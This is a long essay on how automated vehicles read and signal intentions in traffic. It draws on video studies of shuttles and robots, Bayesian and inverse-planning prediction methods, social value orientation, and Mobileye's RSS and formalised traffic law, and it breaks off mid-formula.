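Even standing still can be an action that others have to interpret. In *Stopping Aside*, Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023) studied an automated shuttle that ran through the old centre of Sion, Switzerland, at up to 20 km/h with a human operator on board. Mlynář reviewed eight hours of video from 2016 and 2017 and found 35 cases in which pedestrians stopped and stood aside to let the shuttle pass. He kept 18 in which the operator acknowledged the gesture or the pedestrian visibly stopped or resumed walking.

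One case takes place in a street 2.40 metres wide, which leaves about 15 centimetres on either side of the shuttle. A woman is walking out of the far end, apparently unaware that the shuttle is behind her. A second pedestrian, about to enter, sees the shuttle, stops behind the corner and turns to face its path. The woman, one arm bent, looks hard at this motionless person. After 0.6 seconds she glances over her shoulder and sees the shuttle. She turns back, lets her arm drop and walks on. The other pedestrian's stillness was odd until the woman saw the shuttle, and then she needed no further explanation.

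Mlynář and his co-authors avoid discussing hidden intentions and describe only what anyone could see on the recording. This method is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines are excluded from the practice. If the meaning of a movement is visible, a vehicle's cameras receive much of the same evidence as a pedestrian's eyes. They also suggest that their descriptions could help engineers build the practice into shuttles. But Mlynář relied on his own competence as a pedestrian in Sion to pick out the 35 cases, and a machine would have to acquire that competence.

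### Eleven seconds at the kerb

In "The Halting Problem" (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage of automated vehicles from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts had filmed from the back seat. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one episode in detail.

A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street in the United States with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down. The two adults wave it on, but it stops right next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. The family begins to walk across, but the car starts moving again and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts an apology, explaining that it is a self-driving car.

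When the car slowed, the adults could take this as an offer to let them cross, and they declined it with a wave. A human driver who saw the wave would normally have driven on. The car stopped instead, which seemed to repeat the offer, and that reading became more reasonable with each second it waited. The family then accepted, and the car withdrew the apparent offer. The stop meant "after you" largely because it followed a wave. If a passenger had been climbing out, the same 11-second stop would have meant something else.

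Brown argues that the car did not understand the family's signals. The video is consistent with this, but it cannot show what the software did. The car may have failed to detect the wave, or detected it without treating it as a signal about who should go first. It may also have stopped only because people stood close to its path, then moved off because it predicted they would stay put. Each of these faults needs a different fix. Human drivers misread people too, as Google's test driver did in Mountain View, but a driver who had just waited 11 seconds beside a family would usually realise that she seemed to be letting them go first.

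An empty space can also mislead people. In *The Trouble with Autopilots*, Brown and Laurier (2017) used public videos of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's cars to study how other drivers make sense of such vehicles. VICE reported that Brown collected 93 videos for a magazine article the same year, most of them of Autopilot and only nine of Google's cars. In one video, a human driver takes the gap between two self-driving cars at a red light as a polite invitation to pull in. The system was just keeping a safe distance, but people seldom leave so much room at a red light. In another, a Google car creeps forward at a four-way stop to show that it is about to go, but not far enough, and the other driver misses the signal. The movement was the right kind but too small, which seems like something an engineer could adjust.

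*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) shows that the problem persists, using video of two models of cleaning robot at a large European airport. One robot heads for a gap between the first and second people in a café queue, and they move apart to let it through. It stops and wiggles without advancing, so the second person makes even more room. The robot then turns its wheel fully right and fully left, and finally goes round the far side of the queue, where a third person has to step out of its way. The gap was free floor, but it was also part of a queue, and there was only a counter behind it. Cars face different conditions, but a gap in a line of waiting traffic is also both free space and part of a queue.

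Brown and his colleagues say the robot's movements were not "accountable", the ethnomethodological term for actions that other people can recognise as sensible and whose next step they can anticipate. In *Breaking Ground*, a study of a delivery vehicle on trial in Bern, Mlynář, Nanchen and Ehrenzeller (2025) similarly say a machine is accountable when its actions appear reasonable by common sense and social norms. A machine can meet this definition even if it can't answer for its decisions. Engineers can therefore work on most of the failures in these videos by improving the timing and size of movements, without first deciding whether the vehicle understands anything.

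Timing is difficult because a vehicle cannot drop out of an encounter by stopping. Hannah Pelikan filmed automated shuttle buses in Sweden and studied everyday manoeuvres such as overtaking, as well as intersections. Her early findings, in *Why Autonomous Driving Is So Hard* (2021), suggested that the buses did not behave as cyclists expected. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), she argues that human interaction has no "time-out mode". If people make room for a vehicle, it should take the opportunity quickly, because a hesitant stop leaves them unsure what it will do. Brown adds that at four-way stops in the United States, self-driving cars still take a very long time to decide, then sometimes set off at the same moment as another car and have to stop again.

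People also use signals that a driverless vehicle cannot easily return. *On the Road with an Autonomous Passenger Shuttle* describes video fieldwork in which drivers settle who goes next by nodding, gesturing and lip-reading through their windscreens. In Sion, the shuttle's operator often waved or smiled to thank pedestrians who stood aside, so the courtesy came from a human. Nissan's group designed a light strip to negotiate with pedestrians, but this required constant perception and adjustment far beyond what the system could do, so the final strip only displayed what the vehicle was going to do. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin were not sure that even this would help, since drivers communicate mostly by the way their cars move.

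### Whether the knowledge is collective

The philosopher Stephen Turner accepts that people learn such skills from one another, but denies that they draw on anything collective. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) argues that Collins's evidence concerns social facts, about how people interact. He says this evidence does not establish Collins's conclusion, which is about a collective fact, something that a group possesses.

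On Collins's view, two drivers who merge smoothly in the same town both draw on the town's shared knowledge. On a view like Turner's, each driver has built up habits from a separate history of lessons, near misses and angry horns, and the two sets of habits need not be identical to fit together well enough. Turner (2012), in *Making the Tacit Explicit*, extends this view to how people put their tacit knowledge into words. A local who explains a tricky junction to a visitor may be composing the explanation for the first time, guided by her sense of what this visitor will understand, rather than reciting a rule that every resident has stored.

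Collins could answer that habits alone do not determine who is right. A driver whose habits drift away from everyone else's is at fault, just as a speaker can misuse a word without changing the language. Turner might reply that "at fault" here means little more than that others will object and the driver will have to adjust. Neither reply is decisive, but Turner's position removes one reason for excluding machines. If there is no communal possession, machines cannot be excluded for lacking it, and a learner needs exposure to other people and correction by them. Turner does not show that a machine could learn this way. His account relies on a capacity to understand others that does not depend on concepts, which he presents as something people have.

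### Conventions leave traces in data

Many engineers would reply that conventions affect how people move, so recordings of movement contain evidence of those conventions. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) treats drivers as players in a game, where each one's best move depends on what the others do. Its method uses recorded trajectories to estimate a number for each driver's social preference. A driver who repeatedly brakes to let others in would presumably get a different number from one who closes every gap. Wang and colleagues report significant progress in giving vehicles social abilities of this kind, but warn that a vehicle that wavers between yielding and passing can cause jams or accidents.

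A roundabout near Madrid is a fair test of this reply because drivers there depend so heavily on local custom. In *Driving in Roundabouts*, Sánchez-García and Araújo (2021) describe rush hour at this roundabout, which one of them had used daily for seven years. Cars already in the roundabout have priority, but two drivers heading for an exit where traffic has stopped hold back and let cars in from a side entrance. After 23 seconds the exit clears, and the two drive on and block the entrance again. At the exit, cars from two lanes take turns leaving, although only those in the outer lane may legally do so. If everyone insisted on the rules, the cars at the entrance would have to wait until rush hour was over.

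In what they call an opinion piece, the authors argue that each roundabout has its own methods and that a general theory of traffic flow may mislead. But the custom they describe is fairly regular: drivers give way when their own exit is blocked and stop doing so when it clears. A model trained on enough recordings of that junction could probably learn this, though one trained in another city might not. The claim that no list of features captures a movement's meaning is convincing if the list covers only a single instant, but much less so if it includes the previous ten seconds, the state of the exit and the history of the junction.

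The record may still omit some of what matters. A file of positions and speeds would include the family's walk into the road but not their wave, while camera footage would include both. Recordings of human drivers also show how people treat one another, and people may treat an automated vehicle differently. Brown warned in 2017 that a car that always slows down could encourage others to cut in front of it. The presence of such vehicles would then change the conventions around them. Companies can track these changes by recording their own vehicles' encounters, but they cannot collect all the evidence in advance.

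### What selected clips can establish

Video studies can show that a failure occurs and how it unfolds, but not how often it occurs, because the clips are selected. Someone chooses to film a ride and then to upload it, and a researcher picks out the instructive moments. Fifty awkward stops would be alarming in five hundred encounters with pedestrians but much less so in five million, and we cannot tell from the 18 hours of YouTube footage which number of encounters is closer to the truth. Most of the vehicles in Brown's 2017 collection behaved well.

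Brown, Pelikan and Broth recorded six hours of video at the airport, chose 40 episodes that seemed noteworthy, and transcribed 22 clips of up to a minute each. They write that they did not aim to cover all types of behaviour or to evaluate the robots. People also confuse each other, as when two strangers in a corridor both step the same way twice, so without similar footage of people in the same places, nobody can say how much of the confusion is peculiar to machines.

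The footage also dates quickly. The earlier clips showed hesitant cars, but by December 2025 *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, in The Wall Street Journal, described cars that had become impatient with pedestrians. Passengers disagree about which fault is worse. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China, aged 19 to 29, in October and November 2025. Some thought the cars were overcautious and said they missed human driving norms, while others felt safer because the cars kept to the law. To find out how often an automated vehicle misreads people, researchers would need to count every encounter at a set of junctions, including uneventful ones, and do the same for human drivers there.

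## Inferring intentions from movement

An automated vehicle cannot directly observe what another driver intends to do or its own exact position. Both affect what its sensors measure, so it can infer them from the noisy readings. Engineers call such quantities hidden states, and those who build prediction modules mostly treat misreading a driver or pedestrian as an estimation error.

Engineers have good reasons to represent a driver's intention as a variable in the model. Two cars may approach a junction at the same speed when only one driver means to stop, and a model without this variable must make the same forecast for both. Intentions also tend to last longer than single movements, so a model can combine faint hints over several seconds. Engineers can check the estimate soon afterwards by seeing whether the driver stops. The software does not need intentions of its own for this, and the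 approach fits Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts what people will do from what they want and believe.

### Updating a guess about a driver

Suppose an automated vehicle is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. At this junction 60 per cent of oncoming drivers yield, so the software starts with a probability of 0.6, called the prior. Drivers who are going to yield brake slightly at this distance with probability 0.7. Those who are not going to yield do so with probability 0.2, perhaps because of a bump in the road. The oncoming car brakes slightly. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

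P(yield | braking) = (0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84

The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 drivers, of whom 60 yield and 40 do not. Of the 60 who yield, 42 brake slightly, and of the 40 who do not, 8 brake slightly. So 50 drivers brake slightly, and 42 of them yield. If the oncoming car had not braked, the probability of yielding would have dropped to 0.36.

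A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise 0.84 to about 0.95. In the simplified Mountain View example, where a collision was a thousand times as bad as a successful move was good, the planner needed a probability above 0.999, which would take six such signs. But two speed readings a tenth of a second apart largely measure the same braking, so a model that counts them as separate evidence soon becomes far too confident.

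The 0.84 is the probability of an event. The driver may yield out of courtesy, because a sign requires it, or because she fears the waiting car will pull out anyway. Any of these reasons would make her brake, and the calculation does not distinguish between them.

Some models also include what leads up to a decision. *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021) models how drivers respond to a yellow light. It uses a Bayesian network, which records how some quantities depend on others. One layer contains facts that could influence the driver, a middle layer contains the choice to pass or stop, and another contains signs of that choice. The distance to the junction could be one of the influences, and braking one of the signs. The "intention" in this network is still a choice between two movements, so a driver who stops out of respect for the law and one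 who stops after spotting a police car both count as intending to stop.

The hidden state can also be a whole path. In *Multi-Agent Chance-Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path with Application to Risk-Aware Intelligent Intersection* (2022), the software multiplies each candidate path's prior probability by how well the path fits the car's recent track. The planner then prepares for each path according to its probability.

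### Comparing what drivers intend with what the rules require

Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán (2013), working at the French computer science institute Inria and the carmaker Renault, represent the rules of the road with a separate variable. *Intention-Aware Risk Estimation for General Traffic Situations, and Application to Intersection Safety* defines danger as a mismatch between what a driver intends and what the traffic rules lead others to expect of that driver. The method avoids predicting trajectories and checking whether they cross, because doing this for several interacting vehicles took too long for a real-time warning.

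For junctions without traffic lights, the model gives each car two hidden variables, each of which can be "go" or "stop". The intention variable represents what the driver means to do, which the software estimates mainly from position and speed. A driver who means to stop usually slows down earlier than one who is only slowing for a bend. The expectation variable represents what the driver should do under the traffic rules. The risk is the probability that the intention is "go" while the expectation is "stop". If the software gave a "go" intention a probability of 0.6 and a "stop" expectation a probability of 0.9, and the two were independent, the risk would be 0.54, which is above the warning threshold of 0.3.

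To estimate the probability that a driver ought to stop at a give-way line, the software projects every car forward at constant speed. If a car without priority would reach the junction in three seconds and a car with priority in five, the gap is two seconds. The software then uses statistics on the gaps that drivers accept to compute the probability that two seconds is too short. At a stop sign, the probability that the driver ought to stop is simply 1 until the car reaches the junction.

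Lefèvre and colleagues simulated 240 collisions and 240 safe encounters. The model detected every collision at least 0.6 seconds in advance, and 80 per cent of them at least two seconds in advance, without false alarms. On average, it detected the danger about a second earlier when drivers ran a stop sign than when they stopped and then pulled out, because their speed on the approach showed that they were not going to stop. Left turns across oncoming traffic were the hardest cases, since no line on the road marks where the turning car should wait.

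*Evaluating Risk at Road Intersections by Detecting Conflicting Intentions* (Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán, 2012) also reports 90 staged dangerous encounters between two real cars that shared their positions by radio. Each time, the driver who received the warning braked in time. The researchers acknowledge that the conditions were favourable, because the driver with priority kept below 40 km/h and was ready to brake. In their simulations, with ordinary reaction times, warning that driver would have prevented only 3 per cent of the collisions in which the other car stopped and then pulled out. Automatic braking in the car that pulled out would have prevented 98 per cent of them.

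Unlike the yielding example, this model represents what a driver is expected to do separately from what he intends to do. If he ignores a stop sign, the estimate of his intention changes, but the expectation remains "stop". The expectation also helps to predict the intention, because the model assumes that most drivers comply.

However, part of the standard comes from how drivers behave. French law requires a driver at a give-way junction to yield and make sure there is no danger before entering, but it doesn't specify how large a gap is sufficient. Lefèvre and colleagues therefore used the gaps that drivers typically accept. If engineers took their statistics from a town where drivers habitually force their way into short gaps, doing so would no longer count as a violation. Arguably, the law leaves the gap to drivers' judgement, so common practice is the best available evidence of what it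 requires. That seems right for careful drivers, but somebody has to decide whose driving counts as careful.

Drivers also change what they are entitled to expect of each other while driving. If the driver with priority waves another car through, the second driver intends to go and no longer has to wait. The model has no variable for the wave, so it would presumably still register a hazard.

### Working backwards from rational action

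Inverse planning looks further ahead by asking what a driver's movements have been for. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, built a system called IGP2 at the British company Five AI. It assumes that each driver is heading for one of a limited number of goals and drives there more or less efficiently. The method has four steps:

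1. List the places another car might be heading for, such as each visible exit from a roundabout.
2. For each goal, plan the best route from where the car first came into view. Score the route for travel time, smoothness and distance from the vehicle ahead.
3. Plan the best route that includes everything the car has actually done so far, and score that too.
4. Reduce the probability of each goal according to how much worse the second score is than the first.

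The likelihood of the observed movements given a goal is exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ is the score of the ideal route to that goal and *r*₂ is the score of the route that includes the car's actual movements. Suppose a car on a roundabout moves to the outside lane and slows down. This lowers its score by 0.1 points if it is leaving at the next exit and by 2 points if it is going further round, so the likelihoods are about 0.90 and 0.14. If both goals were equally probable beforehand, the probability that it is leaving at the next exit is now 0.87.

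IGP2 then simulates its own possible manoeuvres, drawing the other cars' goals from these probabilities. In one test, a car slows down and waits at a junction. It would have no reason to stop if it were going straight on, so IGP2 infers that it is waiting to turn across the path of another car. The automated vehicle enters the road while that car waits. It took 7.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for a version that assumed constant speeds and 12.9 for one that always waited for priority traffic to clear. In a simple lane-changing test, all versions took about 6 seconds.

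These tests were simulations in which scripted cars followed preset manoeuvres towards goals, so the other cars had the kind of goal that IGP2 is designed to infer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) describes a later method from the same research programme, GRIT, which used recorded trajectories from four urban locations. Albrecht and colleagues did test IGP2 with a car that behaved irrationally, slowing down as if to leave the roundabout or stop, then suddenly accelerating straight on. A version of IGP2 that relied only on the most probable goal had collisions in 2 to 3 per cent of these runs. The full version, which also allowed for less probable goals, had none.

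In IGP2, a "goal" is a place rather than a purpose, sometimes with the added condition that the car stops there. In one test, a car comes up behind two others waiting at a traffic light and stops, leaving a gap at a junction. Stopping makes no sense for a car trying to get past the junction, so the software adds "stop here" to the car's possible goals. Albrecht and colleagues interpret this as the driver wanting the automated vehicle to merge in front. That may well be true, but the goal doesn't include a reason for stopping. The driver could also be keeping the junction clear because the law requires it, or looking at a phone.

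Rational action also depends on what a person believes. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine point out that methods for inferring intent from behaviour usually assume that the person acts close to optimally. They propose also inferring what people believe about how their actions affect the world. Google's engineers supposed that the bus driver in Mountain View expected the Lexus to stay put, but a system that infers only goals might conclude that the driver was willing to risk a collision.

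### Planning around the other driver's response

Automated vehicles also influence the drivers they observe. A car that edges towards the next lane, for example, may cause the driver behind to slow down. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) include this response in the car's planning. They argue that a car which only predicts other people's trajectories and keeps out of the way is defensive and hard for others to understand.

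The method needs a model of what human drivers care about. Sadigh explains in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that engineers first choose a set of features, such as the distance to other cars and to the edges of the lane. They then record people in a driving simulator and use inverse reinforcement learning to look for the feature weights that make the recorded driving nearly optimal. The weighted sum of the features is the driver's reward function. It represents a preference, such as keeping well away from other cars even if that means driving somewhat slower.

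The planner then solves a leader–follower game. For each action it could take, it computes the human driver's best response, then chooses the action with the best result for the automated vehicle, given that response. This way, the researchers' car learned to merge in front of a person to make them slow down, and to block two lanes so they would move to a third. At a junction, it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first.

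Nobody programmed the vehicle to back up as a signal. A human driver would probably take the movement to mean "after you", and the researchers' user study suggests that people do respond as the planner predicts. But the vehicle does not represent backing up as a gesture. In its model, the human goes first only because that has become the better option.

In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) let the car test its estimates as well. It may inch forward at a junction to find out whether the other driver is attentive or in a hurry, then update its estimate from the reaction. They found that this worked much better than passive observation. People do something similar at four-way stops, although drivers who notice they are being tested may not like it.

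A planner that exploits other people's caution can become a bully. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that game-theoretic planners had begun to cut people off and to creep forward at junctions to go first. One of them, Anca Dragan, had also worked on the 2016 planner. They added a cost for inconveniencing the other driver:

courtesy cost = max(0, the driver's cost given the car's plan − the driver's cost in a comparison case)

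A weight determines how much this cost matters relative to the car's own goals. In simulation, when the weight was higher, the car left a larger gap when merging, or waited and merged behind the human driver. The cost also helped explain how people drove on an American highway.

How considerately an automated car treats a human driver depends largely on the comparison case used to judge whether it has made the human worse off. Sun and colleagues tried three: the automated car is absent, it does everything possible to help, or it carries on as before. When a human wanted to turn right and the automated car was coming from the left, the car slowed down and let the human go first under either of the first two. Under the third, it went first, because carrying on as before left the human no worse off than in the comparison case.

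Whether someone has lost out depends on what they were entitled to, but none of the three comparison cases takes account of signs or priority rules. If traffic from the right has priority, the human was entitled to go first, but a give-way sign facing the human would reverse this. An engineer who chooses the comparison case is therefore deciding who ought to yield, although the choice appears in the formula as a way of measuring inconvenience.

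### Selfishness as an angle

The planners above give typical drivers a typical reward function, but some drivers are more obliging than others. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrow a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how a person weighs rewards to themselves against rewards to someone else. They express it as an angle φ (phi). For two drivers, the first driver's overall score *g*₁ is

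*g*₁ = cos(φ₁) × *r*₁ + sin(φ₁) × *r*₂

where *r*₁ is the reward to that driver and *r*₂ the reward to the other. Suppose that yielding costs a driver 2 points in lost time and gains the other driver 5, while carrying on gives both of them 0. The driver yields if the score is above zero.

| Orientation | Angle φ | Score for yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic: cares only about the other's reward | 90° | 5.0 |
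| Prosocial: weighs both rewards equally | 45° | 2.1 |
| Egoistic: cares only about their own reward | 0° | −2.0 |
| Competitive: wants to come out ahead | −45° | −4.9 |

The angle can take any value in between, and with these numbers a driver yields above about 22 degrees. Drivers cannot announce their angle, so the software estimates it by computing how the driver would move at a range of angles and comparing each result with the actual trajectory. It then uses the best-fitting angle in a game in which every driver makes the best response to the others. The solution gives both the forecast and the automated vehicle's own plan.

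Schwarting and colleagues tested the forecasts on 92 merges recorded on a highway in California. They compared the squared error in predicted position with that of a model that treats each driver separately. Modelling the drivers as purely egoistic players in a game reduced the error by about 5 per cent. Giving drivers the best fixed angle reduced it by 18 per cent, and re-estimating the angle during the encounter reduced it by 25 per cent. Much of the gain therefore comes from dropping the assumption that everybody is selfish, and some of the rest comes from tracking how a driver's apparent attitude changes.

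That last result makes it doubtful that the angle measures character, which should stay fairly constant during a merge. The study also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others. A simple explanation is that a driver whose lane is about to end has to get in somewhere, though competitive people may also choose lanes that require merging. If the simple explanation is right, the angle reflects both the driver's preferences and the situation. It can still help forecast the next few seconds, but it is a poor basis for judging the driver.

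Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making* that it is unfair to class drivers as altruists or egoists from data, because how people drive depends heavily on how urgent their journey is. Their system still infers what surrounding drivers are about to do, but it evaluates its own vehicle by how often it intrudes on space where someone else has the right of way. In the driving simulator CARLA, the system's minimum time gap to other vehicles was 41.8 per cent longer, its average speed 2.5 per cent higher and its average acceleration 23.5 per cent lower. Because the traffic was simulated, these results cannot establish whether real drivers would find the system considerate.

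Right of way also matters when interpreting the angle. A driver who brakes to let someone in on a motorway is being generous, while one who brakes at a give-way sign is obeying the law. If both lose two seconds and save the other driver five, the formula may give them the same angle. Likewise, a driver who takes the priority she is entitled to may come out as egoistic. Adding a penalty to the driver's reward for taking someone else's turn could fix this and would probably improve the forecasts. The norm would then be one more penalty, which the time saved could outweigh for a driver in enough of a hurry. This way of thinking is well established in the field. Wang and colleagues' review of social driving includes maximising benefits and minimising costs in its definition of social interaction.

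### What an intention point is

In large forecasting networks, "intention" has an even weaker sense. To build Motion Transformer, a 2022 network on which several later systems are based, engineers took the endpoints of many recorded trajectories, each a few seconds long. They used an algorithm called k-means to group nearby endpoints and find the centre of each group. They call these centres intention points, and there are 64 for each class of road user. For each point, the network predicts a possible trajectory and refines it using the surrounding traffic and the map.

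An intention point is an average of places where other cars ended up. *MGTR* (2023), which describes a related network, more cautiously calls each of its "intention goals" an implicit motion mode. Someone who pulls into a petrol station to buy fuel and someone who pulls in to turn round may have the same intention point. The difference in purpose hardly matters for avoiding a collision in the next few seconds. It matters more if the station is closed, because the first driver will probably look for another one and the second will turn round as planned.

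The clusters also ignore the road layout, so many of the 64 points fall in places where the car could not sensibly go. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes how to place them using the road map instead. The method focuses on vehicles because they mostly keep to lanes. *ControlMTR* (2024) goes further by searching only the lanes that traffic rules allow the car to take and spacing the points along them.

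This probably helps with most drivers, but it removes the points that stand for illegal manoeuvres, such as driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The network may still predict such a manoeuvre, since it adjusts each trajectory after starting from a point, but it has no starting point that fits. In Lefèvre's model, a driver who intends something the rules forbid is the one to watch. ControlMTR uses the rules to narrow down what a driver is likely to intend, so it cannot use the same points to represent the difference between what a driver intends and what the rules allow.

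The automated vehicle's own intentions need different treatment, because the software already has a destination and doesn't have to guess where the vehicle is going. In *Int2Planner* (2025), the intention points for other cars are clusters, as before, but those for the automated vehicle are evenly spaced along its route. In a robotaxi, a passenger chooses the destination, presumably for a reason. The network represents places along the way and can work without representing that reason.

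### Asking people who wants to cross

Research on pedestrians has produced a variable closer to the everyday idea of an intention. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) is a collection of street videos that researchers at York University filmed from a car in Toronto and published in 2019. The researchers asked observers to watch the pedestrians and judge whether each one wanted to cross in front of the car. A network trained on these answers learns to estimate what an observer would say.

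The difference between a person's intention and an intention point is clearest when the person is waiting. A woman at the kerb who is letting a car go past may not move for ten seconds. Judged by her endpoint, she intends to stay where she is. An observer would say that she wants to cross, which is more useful to an approaching driver because it explains why she might step out as soon as the car slows down.

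The label is still other people's judgement about the pedestrian. Nobody asked the pedestrians Anscombe's question, and someone who looks eager to cross may be waiting for a taxi. Observers draw on their everyday competence as pedestrians, as Mlynář did in Sion. If they agree, their agreement shows how the pedestrian looks to people who know the practice. A human driver has no better evidence, so the observers' judgement is a reasonable target for a vehicle to learn, as long as nobody mistakes their agreement for the pedestrian's own reason.

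Knowing that pedestrians want to cross also doesn't settle who should go first. The family in the Copenhagen researchers' video probably wanted to cross the whole time, even when the two adults waved the car on, but at that moment they intended to let it pass. Observers could have answered "yes, they want to cross" at every point in the clip, and a network that had learned to give this answer perfectly would still have lacked the information the car needed, which was that the adults had yielded to it.

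## Writing traffic norms as explicit rules

The two adults at the kerb had let the car go first, so it was the car's turn. Some engineers want to write such entitlements into software as explicit rules that people can read. The engineers could then check a vehicle's behaviour against the rules before it carries passengers. After a crash, lawyers and road users could argue about whether the vehicle had broken a rule or whether the rule itself was bad.

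### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an influential proposal from the driving-technology company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) note that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. They therefore ask that an automated vehicle never cause an accident, and that it make up for reasonable mistakes by others. This standard comes from tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Its "duty of care" requires people to take reasonable care when they do things that could hurt others.

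The Mobileye researchers also had a practical motive: if engineers could prove mathematically that a planner never causes a collision, they would depend much less on test mileage. The researchers calculated that a company would need more than 30 million miles of driving to show that its cars cause fatal accidents no more often than human drivers do, and 30 billion miles to show that they are a thousand times safer. The company would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are well above the first figure but far below the second.

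RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something other people give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. If you can prevent an accident without causing another, do so.

The first rule becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars going the same way. It assumes the worst case that the rear driver has to allow for. The front car suddenly brakes hard, the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, and then it brakes only moderately:

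*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *ρa*)² / 2*b*ᵣ − *v*𝒻² / 2*b*𝒻

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* (rho) is the rear car's response time and *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*ᵣ, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most *b*𝒻. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds. The rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 metres during the response time, plus 0.4 metres because it is accelerating. It is then travelling at 21.5 m/s and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

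When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions covers one stretch of driving at a time. A car that starts with a safe gap either keeps it or responds in time to restore it, so it also begins the next stretch safely. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for movement along the road with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. Its method also extends the proof to code that runs in simulation.

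### What the numbers decide

Nobody disputes the physics in the formula, but somebody has to choose the constants, and the safe gap depends heavily on them.

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 35 m |
| Front car may stop dead | 68 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² at least | 24 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 63 m |

The front car's braking limit is what a following driver is allowed to assume rather than a measurement, because the car behind cannot know how good the other car's brakes are. A very high limit covers almost every emergency but makes cars keep so far apart that traffic cannot flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set these values.

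The limit also applies to the driver in front, who must not brake harder than it once the gap is unsafe. A driver who fails to respond properly is responsible for the collision. Under this definition alone, someone who brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid a child would be to blame, though most people would blame the car behind, or nobody. The same number is used both to predict braking and to judge it, and the best value for one purpose may be wrong for the other.

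*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a similar point about RSS as a whole. RSS distinguishes assertive driving from aggressive driving, and where the line falls depends on what a particular society accepts. The paper restates RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, independently of the equations of motion.

RSS could have handled the Mountain View collision without a prediction of what the bus driver would do. If the bus was driving straight ahead, only the Lexus was moving sideways into an unsafe gap, so the rules would have required the Lexus to stop moving sideways. This fits the practice of letting traffic pass before pulling out from the kerb. However, the Lexus might have had to wait behind the sandbags for a long time.

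At a junction, a rule based only on position and speed would treat a car approaching a stop sign from a side road as a threat, and traffic on the main road would have to slow down for it. RSS avoids this by giving one route priority. But it also lets a car without priority enter as long as the other car can stop in time, because otherwise no car without priority could enter in dense traffic. A driver on the main road who has to brake hard may well feel that the other car took the right of way.

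### Translating traffic law into logic

Courts do not have to accept Mobileye's reading of the duty of care. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) object that RSS has no legal basis because it does not rest on any country's traffic law. Their group at the Technical University of Munich starts from the law instead. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) explain that this is difficult because the law uses vague concepts such as a safe distance, while a vehicle's behaviour consists of positions, speeds and accelerations.

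*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates German motorway law into temporal logic in four steps. The rule on following distance illustrates the method.

1. **Find the law.** Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations covers the distance between vehicles and also when a driver may brake. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, has a provision on distance too.
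2. **Restate it precisely in ordinary language.** A vehicle must keep far enough behind those ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if they suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in, the driver has a fixed time to restore the gap. Braking becomes a separate rule.
3. **Define the terms.** Each term becomes a statement that software can test. For example, one vehicle is "in front of" another if its rear bumper is further along the road than the other's front bumper.
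4. **Write the formula.** Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "not" and "if".

Let *L* mean that the two vehicles share a lane, *A* that the other one is ahead, *C* that it is cutting in, and *D* that the gap is safe. With three seconds to recover, the rule is:

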